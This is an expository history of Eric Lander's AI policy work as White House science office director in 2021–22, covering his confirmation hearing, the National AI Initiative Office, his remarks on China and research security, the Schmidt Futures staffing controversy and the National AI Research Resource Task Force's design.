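# Eric Lander's AI policy work at the White House science office, 2021–22

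## Biden's instructions and the confirmation hearing, January to May 2021

Eric Lander is a geneticist and mathematician who helped lead the Human Genome Project and then founded the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre attached to MIT and Harvard. From June 2021 to February 2022 he directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across federal agencies.

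Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had dissolved the advisory apparatus that Eisenhower set up in 1957. Its standing has varied with the president. According to Thomas's *Eric Lander Takes Helm at OSTP* (2021), it shrank substantially under Reagan and grew again in the 1990s. In written answers to senators in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2021), Lander called collaboration between agencies central to OSTP's mission and said the office pursues it through the National Science and Technology Council, a body of federal agencies that OSTP leads. The office has no programmes or grant money of its own, so a director who wants something built has to persuade others to build it. Research grants come from agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research outside medicine, and the Department of Energy, and Congress sets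 their budgets.

Biden made Lander the first OSTP director with a seat in the Cabinet. Kelvin Droegemeier, who held the job under President Trump, did not even have the second title of assistant to the president, which many earlier directors had held and which brings direct access to the Oval Office. Cabinet rank gets a director into the meetings where an administration settles its policy, but it adds nothing to the office's legal powers, and it gave Lander no authority over NSF's or any other agency's spending.

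Congress included the National AI Initiative Act in the yearly defence bill, which became law over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, two weeks before Biden announced Lander's nomination. The Act set up the National AI Initiative Office (the Initiative Office) inside OSTP to coordinate federal AI work, and a committee of agencies, co-chaired by the OSTP director, to plan it. It also provided for a National AI Advisory Committee of outside experts appointed by the Commerce Department, and created a Task Force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared facility that would supply researchers and students with computing power and data. Lander would have inherited these bodies whatever his interest in AI, so they are poor evidence of what he wanted. Biden's letter telling him what to work on and Lander's later statements to the Senate are better evidence for the months before he took office.

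### Biden's five questions

Biden wrote to Lander on 15 January 2021, while still president-elect, and the White House released the letter five days later, on inauguration day. Biden modeled *A Letter to Dr. Eric S. Lander* (Biden, 2021) on one that Franklin Roosevelt sent to his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, in 1944. Bush's reply, the report *Science—the Endless Frontier*, became the basis for the National Science Foundation. Biden asked five questions, one more than Roosevelt: what the pandemic could teach about public health, how science could help with climate change, how the United States could lead in the technologies of the future, how all Americans could share in the benefits, and how to keep American science healthy over the long term. He wanted recommendations that would set a course for the next 75 years, but he gave no deadline and promised no budget.

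Biden's letter mentions AI only once, under the third question. That question asked how the country could make sure it led the world in the technologies and industries that matter most to its prosperity and security, "especially in competition with China". Biden wrote that new technologies, "from artificial intelligence to synthetic biology", were emerging ever faster, and that each could affect jobs, equity and national security. He gave more space to the rivalry, writing that other countries, China above all, were making unprecedented investments and doing everything they could to "eclipse America's scientific and technological leadership".

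Biden asked mostly about spending and institutions. He wanted Lander to work out the right level of national investment and the "pillars of a national strategy" that would speed up research and development in critical technologies. He also asked which structures, infrastructure and policies would help technology move faster from the laboratory to development and then to market, how to strengthen ties between universities, industry and government, and how to ensure that new technology would create good jobs rather than eliminate them. None of this is specific to AI, and Lander could have answered the whole question with a plan for batteries and biotechnology. Biden did not ask what rules AI should be subject to or how dangerous it might become.

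Two other passages bear on what Lander said later. In one, Biden said that the right American strategy would "necessarily differ from that of our competitors", so the United States could match China's spending without copying its methods. In the other, part of the fifth question, he asked how the country could remain a magnet for the best minds in the world. Many of those people are Chinese, and a government that treats China as its main technological rival will be tempted to treat Chinese scientists as a risk. Lander returned to this problem several times in office.

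### The hearing of 29 April

Lander could serve as the president's science adviser without the Senate's consent, but Thomas notes that he made no public remarks in that role while he waited for confirmation as OSTP director. His hearing before the Senate Commerce Committee is therefore the main public record of his plans before he started. Peterson reported in *Lander Nomination Grinds Its Way Through Senate* (2021) that senators of both parties spent part of the hearing questioning him about two 2012 meetings that the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein attended, a 2016 essay that played down the work of two women on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and his 2018 toast to James Watson, a biologist known for racist and sexist remarks. Diversity in science took up much of the hearing, according to *Senate Holds Nomination Hearing for Top White House Science Advisor* (2021) by FABBS, the federation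 of behavioural and brain science societies.

It was also the main subject of Lander's prepared statement. Lander (2021), in *Eric S. Lander Opening Remarks*, went through Biden's questions quickly, reducing them to four by leaving out the one on the long-term health of science. The technology question became how to keep America "the world leader in the technologies of the future", followed by Biden's own phrase about competition with China. Lander dropped the references to industries, prosperity and national security. He moved the question ahead of climate change, though the order may not mean much. He added the words "And, very importantly" before the question about sharing the fruits of science among all Americans.

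The statement does not mention China again. Most of the rest is a case for inclusion and an account of Lander's life, including his childhood in Brooklyn, his 1989 testimony against shoddy DNA evidence, the genome project and the Broad Institute. When he spoke of national leadership in his own words, he tied it to who gets to be a scientist. He said that leaving people out was unfair and a great risk to the country's success, because "to lead the world, we're going to need everyone". He promised a plan to raise the numbers of women and underrepresented people in science and technology professions by 50 per cent.

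Lander's prepared statement never uses the words "artificial intelligence". It comes closest in a promise that OSTP's work would be "rooted in equity", on issues "from STEM inclusion to algorithmic bias". Algorithmic bias is the tendency of some automated systems to make worse or harsher decisions about some groups of people than about others, for instance in hiring or lending. The statement's only reference to AI therefore presented it as a question of fairness inside the United States. Lander had some basis for this in Biden's letter, which included equity among the things that new technologies could affect. But Biden had made that point under the heading of competition with China, and Lander separated it from that subject.

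Lander said more about China when senators asked about industrial policy. John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, asked what private research and development could contribute to national initiatives. Lander replied that the government should do more to close the "gaps" between fundamental research and industrial use. Peterson quotes him as saying it could build infrastructure that many start-ups need but cannot afford, and reduce the risk of technologies that no sensible investor would yet back. Both are arguments from market failure: the work is worth doing, but no single firm can justify paying for it, so a public body has to act first.

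An argument of that kind can justify a great deal of state direction, but Lander put a limit on it. He said the United States had to act "in an American way", by which he meant free enterprise. "We watch China doing this in the way of a civil-military fusion", he said, and that was not the American way. Civil-military fusion is the Chinese policy of joining civilian research and industry to military technology development, so that advances in one serve the other. Lander's answer is close to Biden's line about a strategy that differs from the competitors', but it names a specific practice he would not copy. He treated China as an example to avoid at least as much as a rival. In the exchange as Peterson reports it, he did not connect any of this with AI.

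Lander took his example from biology, as one would expect after his three decades in genomics. When Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, asked about ARPA-H, the agency Biden had proposed for high-risk medical research, Lander repeated his argument about gaps. He illustrated it with a general method for steering drugs to particular types of cell, which he thought neither an ordinary government research grant nor a sensible start-up would pay for. The example suggests that the argument was partly his own and did not come only from Biden's third question. So do his prepared remarks, in which he had praised the Broad Institute for letting scientists take on problems "at whatever scale is needed".

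Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, asked the sharpest question on China. It concerned the Endless Frontier Act, a bill then before the committee that would have raised federal research funding by over $100 billion, much of it through NSF, to keep the United States ahead of China in a list of key technologies. Lee, who did not dispute that China was a competitor, objected that the bill's only response to the Chinese Communist Party was to give NSF more money, which could be counterproductive, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' summary, *Senate Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on OSTP Nominee*.

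"I think our competition with China is incredibly important," Lander answered. He added that the need to "win in these different technologies" made it appropriate to find ways of moving work from fundamental research into industry. This is the most competitive language on record from him before he took office. His reply was incomplete, because Lee had accepted the goal and questioned the means. Lander restated the goal and described a kind of spending he favoured, without saying why NSF was the right agency to do it or why a large increase would not do the harm Lee feared. He may have been avoiding a commitment on a bill the committee had yet to vote on. When Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, objected to the bill's focus on NSF and made the case for the Energy Department's laboratories, Lander said that the two agencies did complementary work and, according to Peterson, took no position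 on specific proposals.

### Where AI came up, and where it did not

Neither Peterson nor AAMC reports a senator asking Lander about AI or Lander raising it. His written answers to Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the committee, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, cover conflicts of interest, diversity, cancer screening and scientific publishing. They don't mention AI or China, although Warnock asked how Lander would bring the agencies together, which would have been a natural place to mention the new Initiative Office. These documents are only part of the record. Any written question on AI from a Republican senator would be in the full 250-page record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Dr. Eric S. Lander* (2024), numbered S. Hrg. 117-815. For now, the available documents show only that Lander didn't mention AI by name in his prepared remarks, his answers to Cantwell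 and Warnock, or the replies reported by Peterson and AAMC.

Lander's nomination was also linked to AI through the Broad Institute's funding and board. Just after Lander left the institute, it announced a $150 million endowment from the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt for a centre that would apply machine learning to biology. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became chair of the institute's board. He had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had recently made what Peterson calls "highly ambitious recommendations" for federal support of AI. Lander told the committee that he would probably return to the Broad after leaving government, and he promised in writing to stay out of any decision that could send it federal money.

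He also owned shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. In a letter dated 20 April (Office of Government Ethics, 2021), he promised to sell them within 90 days of confirmation. Until he sold them, he would not take part, without a waiver, in any particular matter with a direct and predictable effect on the company. For up to three months, the director responsible for AI policy might therefore have had to step aside from some decisions about one of the largest AI developers. None of this shows that Schmidt or Google shaped his views on AI.

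### Whose contest with China?

On the evidence up to May 2021, Lander accepted the idea of a contest with China but kept it separate from AI, although he is commonly described as having framed AI as part of it. He repeated Biden's phrase about the contest in his opening statement, told Lee that it was "incredibly important", and spoke of winning. But it was Biden who wrote AI into the contest, and when Lander himself raised a subject close to AI, it was bias.

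As a nominee, Lander was speaking for the president's programme, and he didn't need to name every technology in it for his listeners to know which ones he meant. The Endless Frontier Act put AI first on its list of key technologies, so if "these different technologies", in his answer to a question about that bill, referred to the bill's list, the phrase included AI. Lander probably did think the United States should beat China in AI. But nothing in the hearing suggests that AI had a special place in his thinking about China, ahead of biotechnology or clean energy.

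Lander also came to the job without a settled view of China. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), a Washington think tank that kept a file on Biden's appointees, found no published opinions of his on China from before June 2021. The same file, ICAS's *Eric Lander*, shows how the usual description can arise. It lists a magazine article on AI and civil rights that he co-wrote in October 2021 among his statements bearing on China. The article mentions no country, as ICAS acknowledges. ICAS made the connection itself, citing reports of China's progress in AI at the time to justify the entry.

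### The vote

The committee sent the nomination to the full Senate by voice vote on 20 May. Six Republicans, including Lee, recorded their opposition. Cantwell (2021), in *Opening Statement at Executive Session*, said that she and Lander had agreed that his "very first task" would be to bring more women and minorities into science. She hoped the committee would receive a progress report every six months.

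The Senate confirmed him on 28 May, also by voice vote. The White House called the vote unanimous, but individual votes were not recorded. Lee (2021), in *Confirmation of Eric S. Lander*, had his opposition entered in the Congressional Record on 7 June and explained that senators had agreed to do without a recorded vote. He objected mainly because Lander had given no assurance of limits on research using fetal tissue and embryos. He also called the spending in the Endless Frontier Act imprudent. The Senate had postponed its final vote on the package containing that bill just before it confirmed Lander, so when he started work on 2 June, Congress had not yet decided how much to spend on the competition he had been asked to help win.

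## The National AI Initiative Office under Lander, June 2021 to February 2022

The National AI Initiative Office was almost five months old when Lander took it over on 2 June 2021. The Trump White House had set it up on 12 January, eight days before Biden's inauguration. Its website, AI.gov, opened on 5 May, while Lander was still waiting for Senate confirmation, and the White House announcement quotes Kei Koizumi, who was running OSTP in the meantime. Lander therefore deserves no credit for creating the office or launching its website. He could affect only how the administration used the office from June onwards, and the law gave him less room to do that than the office's name suggests.

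### The office Lander inherited

The outgoing administration had described the office in large terms. According to the January White House announcement, it would oversee and implement the national AI strategy and act as the "central hub" for coordinating federal AI research and policymaking. The legal duties are more modest. The U.S. Code gives the office's director four of them:

- provide technical and administrative support to the interagency committee on AI and to the Advisory Committee of outside experts
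- act as the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, companies, universities, states and others
- conduct regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organisations
- promote access across the government to the technology and expertise that the programme produces

The office's four duties are mostly those of a secretariat. None of them lets it set other agencies' budgets, approve their research or make rules for companies.

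The Act required the interagency committee to write a strategic plan for AI within two years, update the plan at least every three years, and propose a coordinated AI budget each year. The Trump White House had given this job to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had existed since 2018. The OSTP director co-chaired the committee and chose each year whether the other co-chair would come from the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department. Lander probably had more formal influence over AI as co-chair than through the Initiative Office.

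Lynne Parker ran the office from day to day. She was a roboticist whose 1994 MIT dissertation was on software that helps robots cooperate. She joined OSTP in 2018 and stayed on when the administration changed. The Associated Press called her "America's first AI czar" in a June 2021 profile, but she had few of the resources that title implies. FedScoop's *The federal government gets a central AI website in AI.gov* reported that she had four policy advisers and had kept a second post as deputy federal chief technology officer. The office relied on the agencies it was supposed to coordinate for some of its staff and money. Under the Act, agencies could lend it staff, and the OSTP director had to send Congress a yearly estimate of the office's costs and what each agency would contribute.

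AI.gov grouped the government's AI work under six "strategic pillars": innovation, trustworthy AI, education and training, infrastructure, applications, and international cooperation. These were in place before Lander arrived, and most came from the previous administration. Trump's 2019 executive order on AI had five lines of effort, covering research investment, federal computing and data, technical standards, the workforce, and work with allies, and the Act wrote them into law. The AI.gov announcement also lists trustworthy AI among the aims of the initiative that Congress created, so it does not appear to be a Biden administration addition.

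### What coordination meant in practice

Parker's staff supported the committees and worked with them to list and describe what the agencies were doing. The office shared some of this work with the coordinating staff of NITRD, a federal programme for computing and networking research that dates back to a 1991 law. For example, NITRD (2021) published an inventory of federally supported AI testbeds on 17 December. A testbed is a facility where researchers can try out an AI system under realistic conditions, compare it with others on common benchmarks and check whether results can be reproduced. The inventory helped researchers find existing facilities but did not fund new ones.

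In December 2021 OSTP sent Congress the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021), the first of these yearly reports to cover the National AI Initiative. It set out each agency's AI research spending for three fiscal years and described the National AI Research Institutes, a network of research centres led mainly by NSF. Congress wanted these figures so that someone could judge whether spending was balanced across the programme. FedScoop reported from the supplement that the administration was requesting $1.7 billion for civilian AI research, 8.8 per cent more than the year before. The Initiative Office helped compile the figures but had no power to reallocate the money, which belonged to the agencies.

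The Act also required the report within 90 days of the president's budget request, which Biden sent on 28 May. The supplement appears to be the report that Congress ordered, and if so, it was more than three months late.

Lander signed the covering letter, which is the closest he came to a statement on federal AI research as a whole. He wrote that NITRD was helping to turn AI, powerful computers and data science into "medical breakthroughs and equitable mitigation of climate change", and named trustworthiness as one of the problems the institutes were studying. He also wrote about American technological leadership and technologies "made in the United States by U.S. workers". He did not mention China or any danger from AI. Staff usually draft letters of this kind, so this one is better evidence of OSTP's official position than of Lander's own thinking.

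Lander had a stronger instrument in the annual memo on research priorities, which the heads of OSTP and the budget office both sign and which guides agencies in drafting their budget requests. According to AIP's *White House Sets R&D Priorities Across Agencies* (2021), the memo of 27 August 2021 put AI first in a list of eight "critical and emerging" technologies that agencies should favour, ahead of quantum information science and biotechnology. Agencies were to use these technologies, along with the government's own data, on problems in public health, climate science and disaster resilience. AIP notes that the Trump administration had promoted emerging technologies in the same way, so Lander's first memo mostly continued existing policy on AI.

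### Which dangers Lander spoke about

In the same memo, agencies were asked to reduce "catastrophic biological, nuclear, and cyber risks", a list that did not include AI. Lander took catastrophe seriously in his own field, and one of his goals was to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a viral outbreak. When he spoke about harm from AI, he meant harms other than catastrophe.

Lander made his clearest statement on 8 September 2021, when the Department of Commerce announced the Advisory Committee and invited nominations. He said that recent advances in AI must be "matched by similar progress in ensuring that AI is trustworthy", and that AI must ensure "fairness and protections for civil rights". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, also spoke of equity, but she began with economic growth and competitiveness, which Lander did not mention. A month later, in a magazine article, Lander and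 Alondra Nelson, his deputy for science and society, proposed a bill of rights for an AI-powered world. His statement and the article both follow from the remark about algorithmic bias in his Senate testimony.

The Commerce announcement explains "trustworthy" with a list that includes security, reliability and safety as well as privacy and bias, so Lander's statement doesn't exclude the worry that a powerful system might do something its makers never intended. On the public evidence, though, that worry was not one of his themes. His first-day letter, his posts on research security, his statement on the Advisory Committee and his letter to Congress contain nothing about people losing control of AI or about AI causing a catastrophe. Nor does ICAS's list of his speeches and articles, though ICAS was collecting remarks relevant to China and might have passed over one about AI safety. He may have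 raised the subject in a speech or a private meeting.

In the Act, Congress told the Advisory Committee to advise on "progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The committee must also consider whether the federal programme deals adequately with safety and security. In its announcement, the Department of Commerce shortened the first of these subjects to the state of AI science. Lander said he looked forward to learning from the committee, but he left before the department named its 27 members, who included people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and several universities. They first met on 4 May 2022.

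Outsiders did raise catastrophic risk with OSTP. At the start of February 2022, the office asked the public how to revise the national plan for AI research, with comments due by 4 March (NITRD, *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2022). The Act required a plan by the end of that year, so the request is little evidence of Lander's priorities. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, commented on seven of the existing plan's eight strategies in its *RFI Response* (2022).

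On safety, the institute argued that harm from AI would become more frequent as more people used it, and more severe as they used it in higher-stakes settings. It said catastrophic harm might become more likely as AI was used in crucial sectors such as agriculture, and as general-purpose systems spread across many sectors at once. It wanted safety research to look ahead to more advanced systems, because methods that work on current systems may need changing. It also warned that military rivals can push each other into building unsafe AI, and suggested including China in international AI forums where appropriate. The institute addressed all this to Nelson because Lander had left by then.

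### China, in office

Lander talked about China more as director than he had as a nominee, but very little of what he said concerned AI. His first-day letter, which the White House published on 2 June, listed "international competition in the technologies of the future" among the country's challenges, after pandemics and the climate crisis, but did not mention China or AI. The same day, *Nature* asked him about US measures against research espionage, which scientists said had damaged partnerships with China. In the reply that ICAS reprints, he called industrial espionage unacceptable but said the remedy should not impose huge burdens, turn away foreign collaborators or "promote racism and anti-Asian feelings".

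In his work on China, Lander spent much of his effort trying to strike that balance in the research security rules, which are meant to stop foreign governments from improperly acquiring publicly funded research. The Trump administration had issued a memorandum on the subject in its last week, but without instructions for carrying it out. Lander (2021), in *Clear Rules for Research Security and Researcher Responsibility*, promised instructions within 90 days on what researchers must disclose about their outside ties, what happens to those who break the rules, and which security programmes large research institutions must run. He accused the Chinese government, among others, of working "vigorously to illicitly acquire" American research and sometimes stealing it. He also said that officials must never single out scientists for investigation because of race or ethnicity, and he called the idea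 of making scientists return honorary degrees from Chinese universities "pointless or performative".

The guidance took nearly five months. Lander introduced it on 4 January 2022 in *Guidance for U.S. Scientific Research Security That Preserves International Collaboration* (Lander, 2022). He repeated the charge against China's government, then made his strongest argument for restraint. He wrote that the country's great advantage was its power to attract talent, noting that three of the four American winners of the 2021 scientific Nobel Prizes were immigrants. He warned that if security policy weakened that power or stirred up prejudice against Asian Americans, the United States would hurt itself more than any rival could. He gave agencies 120 days to develop model grant forms, so that researchers could report the same facts in the same way to each agency. He conceded that the guidance did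 not settle how the government would use those facts when deciding whom to fund, which was probably the most important question for a scientist with ties to China.

Neither post mentions AI, but the rules applied to AI researchers with federal grants as they did to grant holders in other fields. Lander was answering Biden's question about how to keep attracting the best minds as much as the one about competition.

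Lander's other remarks on foreign rivalry are similar. On 13 July 2021 he spoke on a panel about the Quad, the grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, which had started a working group on emerging technologies in March. ICAS reports that he gave the Quad a central role in those technologies and stressed cooperation. AI was at least part of the context, since the host was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence. But Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, gave the best-known speech there on AI and rival powers. Peterson (2021) reported in *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy* that Blinken wanted democracies to offer their own model for governing AI, as an alternative to "techno-authoritarianism".

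Lander came close to the same idea in December, when OSTP launched its International Grand Challenges on Democracy-Affirming Technologies alongside Biden's Summit for Democracy. He said no technology was guaranteed to support democratic values, and that people had to ensure technology was "developed responsibly and used responsibly". This plainly applies to AI and to surveillance in China, but ICAS notes that the announcement didn't name China, and Lander speaks of technology in general in the passage ICAS quotes. Six days later, speaking about clean energy at a meeting of geophysicists, he did name China, warning against having to buy the technologies of the future from "our competitors — like China".

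ICAS also connects AI with competition by citing a 12 October speech in which Lander said that a country fielding only part of its team could not compete. It links the remark to the thinking behind his magazine article. The quoted remark is about who gets to take part in science, which was also his main theme at his confirmation hearing.

Parker was the OSTP official who directly connected AI with China. She told the Associated Press that like-minded countries were joining to show how to use AI without the human rights violations seen "in China and other authoritarian countries". She was looking closely at European plans to limit risky uses of AI, and in November *Fortune* ran an interview with her headlined *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation* (Reilly, 2021). Under Trump she had warned against "top-down" rules. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the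 University of Washington, told the Associated Press that the new AI.gov presented AI as a project for improving humanity, whereas the Trump administration had spoken of a race to win. That change in tone predates Lander's arrival.

### Eric Schmidt and OSTP's staff

Eric Schmidt chaired both the commission that hosted the July summit and the board of Lander's former institute, the Broad. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission called for much more federal spending on AI, largely to keep ahead of China. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) objected that the commission had proposed no specific protections for individuals, and that Schmidt had money in companies that stood to gain from its advice. One was Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military.

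On 28 March 2022, after Lander had left, Politico reported that Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly helped to pay people working at OSTP. A 1970s law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofit groups, which can go on paying them. As a company, Schmidt Futures could not lend staff this way, but it gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, which could. Grassley (2023), a letter to OSTP from the Republican senator Charles Grassley, summarizes Politico's account of the main case. In August 2021 an OSTP official wrote in an email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. Aidinoff spent six weeks at OSTP as a fellow of the federation. The fellowship ended when he became OSTP's acting chief of staff.

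Citing the same reporting, Winters adds that OSTP's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship backed by Schmidt money, and that two officials kept working part-time at the Broad. Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, later filed a whistleblower complaint over the potential conflicts of interest, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the matter at the confirmation hearing for Lander's successor. He found "something unseemly" in a billionaire's foundation reportedly paying a White House office's staff.

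Schmidt Futures denied any undue influence in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), published the same day as Politico's article. It said that OSTP was chronically underfunded and had relied on pooled philanthropic money for over 25 years. Schmidt Futures said it was one of 20 contributors to the federation's fund and had no control over whom the fund placed or what they worked on. It also said that OSTP made its own appointments and policy, and that the article had given no example to the contrary.

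The last point is fair as far as AI is concerned. The reporting describes who paid some of OSTP's staff, and Grassley's and Winters's accounts of it identify no AI decision that Schmidt changed and no one in Parker's office on his payroll. Lander's statements on AI stressed civil rights and were closer to EPIC's concerns than to the commission's. More money for AI research suited Schmidt, but Congress and the Trump administration had wanted that too. Even without proof of influence, there was an ethical problem, because an office that advises the president on AI had accepted help with its payroll from a major investor in AI companies. The office's own lawyers were worried enough to step in.

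Lander announced his resignation on 7 February 2022, after a White House investigation concluded that he had bullied and intimidated subordinates. He left on 18 February, and Nelson took over the director's duties.

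## The National AI Research Resource Task Force, 2021 to 2023

Training a large AI model takes a lot of computing power and data, and by 2020 few university researchers could afford enough of either. Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) reported that Google had needed nearly $1.5 million of computing to train the chatbot Meena. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, at more than $25 million. By comparison, Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, a leading academic centre in the field, had a total budget of $90 million in 2019.

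AI researchers moved to companies, which had the computers they needed. Ho and colleagues report that in 2011 new AI PhDs were about as likely to join a university as a company, but ten years later two-thirds went to industry and fewer than a quarter to universities. They also cite OpenAI's list of 15 well-known advances between 2012 and 2018, of which companies made 11, including all eight from 2015 onwards. OpenAI drew up the list to show the importance of computing power, so it probably exaggerates how far companies dominated AI research in general, though the trend is hard to dispute for research that needs very large computers.

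Researchers were also short of data. The large technology companies collect it from their customers, while federal agencies hold a great deal that outside researchers cannot easily get. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) proposed a "national research cloud" to supply both computing and data, and in March 2020 the leaders of 22 universities signed its open letter to the president and Congress. The idea was more than a year old when Lander took office.

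### The mandate and the launch

In the National AI Initiative Act, Congress told NSF to set up the Task Force in consultation with OSTP. Its job was to "investigate the feasibility and advisability" of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and to write a plan for one. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) reprints Congress's list of what the plan had to cover, including goals, ownership, governance, computing, obstacles to using government data, security, privacy and civil rights, and long-term funding. The Task Force could only make recommendations and had no money to build anything. Its work was to end within 90 days of its final report.

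OSTP and NSF announced the Task Force on 10 June 2021, eight days after Lander started work. In the White House announcement, he said that "America's economic prosperity hinges on foundational investments in our technological leadership" and that the research resource would open opportunities for "bright minds from across America". As at his confirmation hearing, he tied national leadership to who gets to take part in science. He did not name China or any other rival. He also did not mention privacy or civil rights, although Congress had made them part of the Task Force's job. He did stress civil rights when he spoke about the Advisory Committee that September.

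Lynne Parker, who ran the Initiative Office, and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF co-chaired the Task Force. Lander was not a member. He had been in office for little more than a week when OSTP and NSF appointed the members, so they had probably chosen most of them before he arrived.

Government, universities and private organisations each held four of the 12 seats. Besides the two chairs, the government members were Frederick Streitz of the Energy Department and Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The university members were Julia Lane of New York University, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione of the University of Texas at Austin. The others were Daniela Braga of the data company DefinedCrowd, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Andrew Moore of Google, and Mark Dean, who had retired from IBM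 and the University of Tennessee.

These members knew the subject well, and some of their employers stood to gain from the plan. Moore was a senior executive at Google's cloud business, Stanzione ran a large academic computing centre, and Li had been an early supporter of the Stanford proposal. No civil rights group had a seat. A coalition of civil rights and technology organisations complained about this to OSTP in July 2021, according to the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021). The two institutes study the social effects of AI and became the plan's main critics.

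### Eleven public meetings

The Task Force first met on 28 July 2021. Parker explained the mandate and Gianchandani led the discussion. Lander has no role in the White House account of the meeting. Gianchandani described federal trials of commercial cloud computing, in which researchers rent time on the computers of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and officials from the National Institutes of Health presented their own version.

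By the time Lander left OSTP on 18 February 2022, the Task Force had held five of its 11 meetings. Those five covered governance, data, privacy and civil rights, and user needs. Manish Parashar had replaced Gianchandani as NSF's co-chair in October 2021. The first request for public comment, open from July to 1 October 2021, drew 84 responses. Respondents included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the American Civil Liberties Union.

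The Task Force approved its interim report on 20 May 2022, and OSTP released it five days later. The NAIRR Task Force (2022) set the aim of strengthening and "democratizing" American AI research while protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Stanford HAI (2022) said the report "aligned very closely" with its own white paper, by Ho and colleagues. The alignment is less surprising because Li co-directed HAI and served on the Task Force.

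A second request for comment drew 24 responses. OSTP and NSF set aside two hours for a public listening session on 23 June, but only eight people spoke and it finished in 55 minutes. Participants in the consultation were mostly organisations with an existing interest in AI.

At the launch, OSTP and NSF had promised the final report for November 2022. By May 2022 they had moved the date to the end of the year, according to the White House's *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022). Parker stepped down as co-chair in August, and Tess DeBlanc-Knowles of the Initiative Office took over. The members voted on the final text on 13 January 2023, and the White House published it on 24 January, about two months after the original deadline and 11 months after Lander had left. Arati Prabhakar, the new OSTP director, signed the covering letter with the head of NSF.

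### The final design

The Task Force did not want one agency to own the whole facility, because that agency might favour its own mission. It recommended, by majority opinion, that NSF act as the "administrative home". NSF would house a small management office and pay an outside organisation, the Operating Entity, to run the facility day to day. A Steering Committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the direction, and the director of the Initiative Office, Parker's old post, would chair it.

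Universities, national laboratories and companies would compete for federal money to supply computing, data or training, and users would reach all of it through one website. The Operating Entity would not own most of the computers. The NAIRR Task Force wanted at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. OpenAI's GPT-3, the Task Force's benchmark for a large model, had 175 billion.

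US-based researchers, teachers and students could use the facility if they belonged to an American university, nonprofit or government body. Start-ups and small businesses would qualify if they had won certain federal research grants. Larger companies could have only limited access, for research in the public interest. Eligibility was broader than in the Stanford proposal. Ho and colleagues had wanted to begin with university faculty, partly because the country has over 31 million small businesses and they saw no easy way to decide which ones do research.

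Users would spend credits, priced according to the cost of computing time or storage. An agency could award credits along with a research grant, or a researcher could apply to the Operating Entity. The Operating Entity's director could reserve 5 to 10 per cent of the total for emergencies such as a pandemic.

The facility would store data in an open zone, available to anyone with an account, and a secure zone for legally protected information such as health records. Where possible, the Operating Entity would keep data next to the computers that process it, because a training set can run to many terabytes and take hours to move. Researchers with access to the facility would still need approval through existing channels to use restricted government data.

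To protect privacy and civil rights, the NAIRR Task Force proposed an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people, who would help the Operating Entity write criteria for judging research proposals, datasets and other resources. The Operating Entity would quarantine datasets with legal or discriminatory problems, but keep an archive of retired ones so that researchers could study the faults. Every user would take yearly training. The Task Force also told the Operating Entity to draw on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is the clearest link between the final design and anything Lander had personally championed. OSTP had published the Blueprint in October 2022, a year after Lander and Nelson proposed such a bill.

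The review was limited because the board would only advise and the Operating Entity would select its members. The Task Force also left the criteria for someone else to write, so readers could not tell from the report which projects would fail.

Suppose a professor at a small public university wants to train a model that finds early lung disease in chest scans, and to check that it works equally well for patients of every race. Under the plan, the group would go through these steps:

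1. The professor and students create accounts and complete the training on privacy and civil rights.
2. They fill in a short form for a "startup" allocation, worth about $1,000 of computing. Staff check that they are eligible and answer within two weeks.
3. They test their code on public scans in the open zone and work out how much computing the full project needs.
4. They submit a longer research proposal with that estimate and details of their funding. A panel of reviewers, which meets every three months, can accept it, reject it, cut the amount or send them to a different machine. If they have a federal grant that already includes credits, they can skip this step.
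5. To use confidential hospital records, they get permission from whoever controls the data, sign a security agreement and work in the secure zone. The zone's managers monitor their access and control what they take out.
6. The Operating Entity lists the project, its members, its data and its questions in a public register. The group publishes its results and, as far as the law allows, its code and data.

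If the group ran out of credits, it could ask for more or buy them. The Task Force wanted the rules to allow justified top-ups because the computing needs of AI projects are hard to predict.

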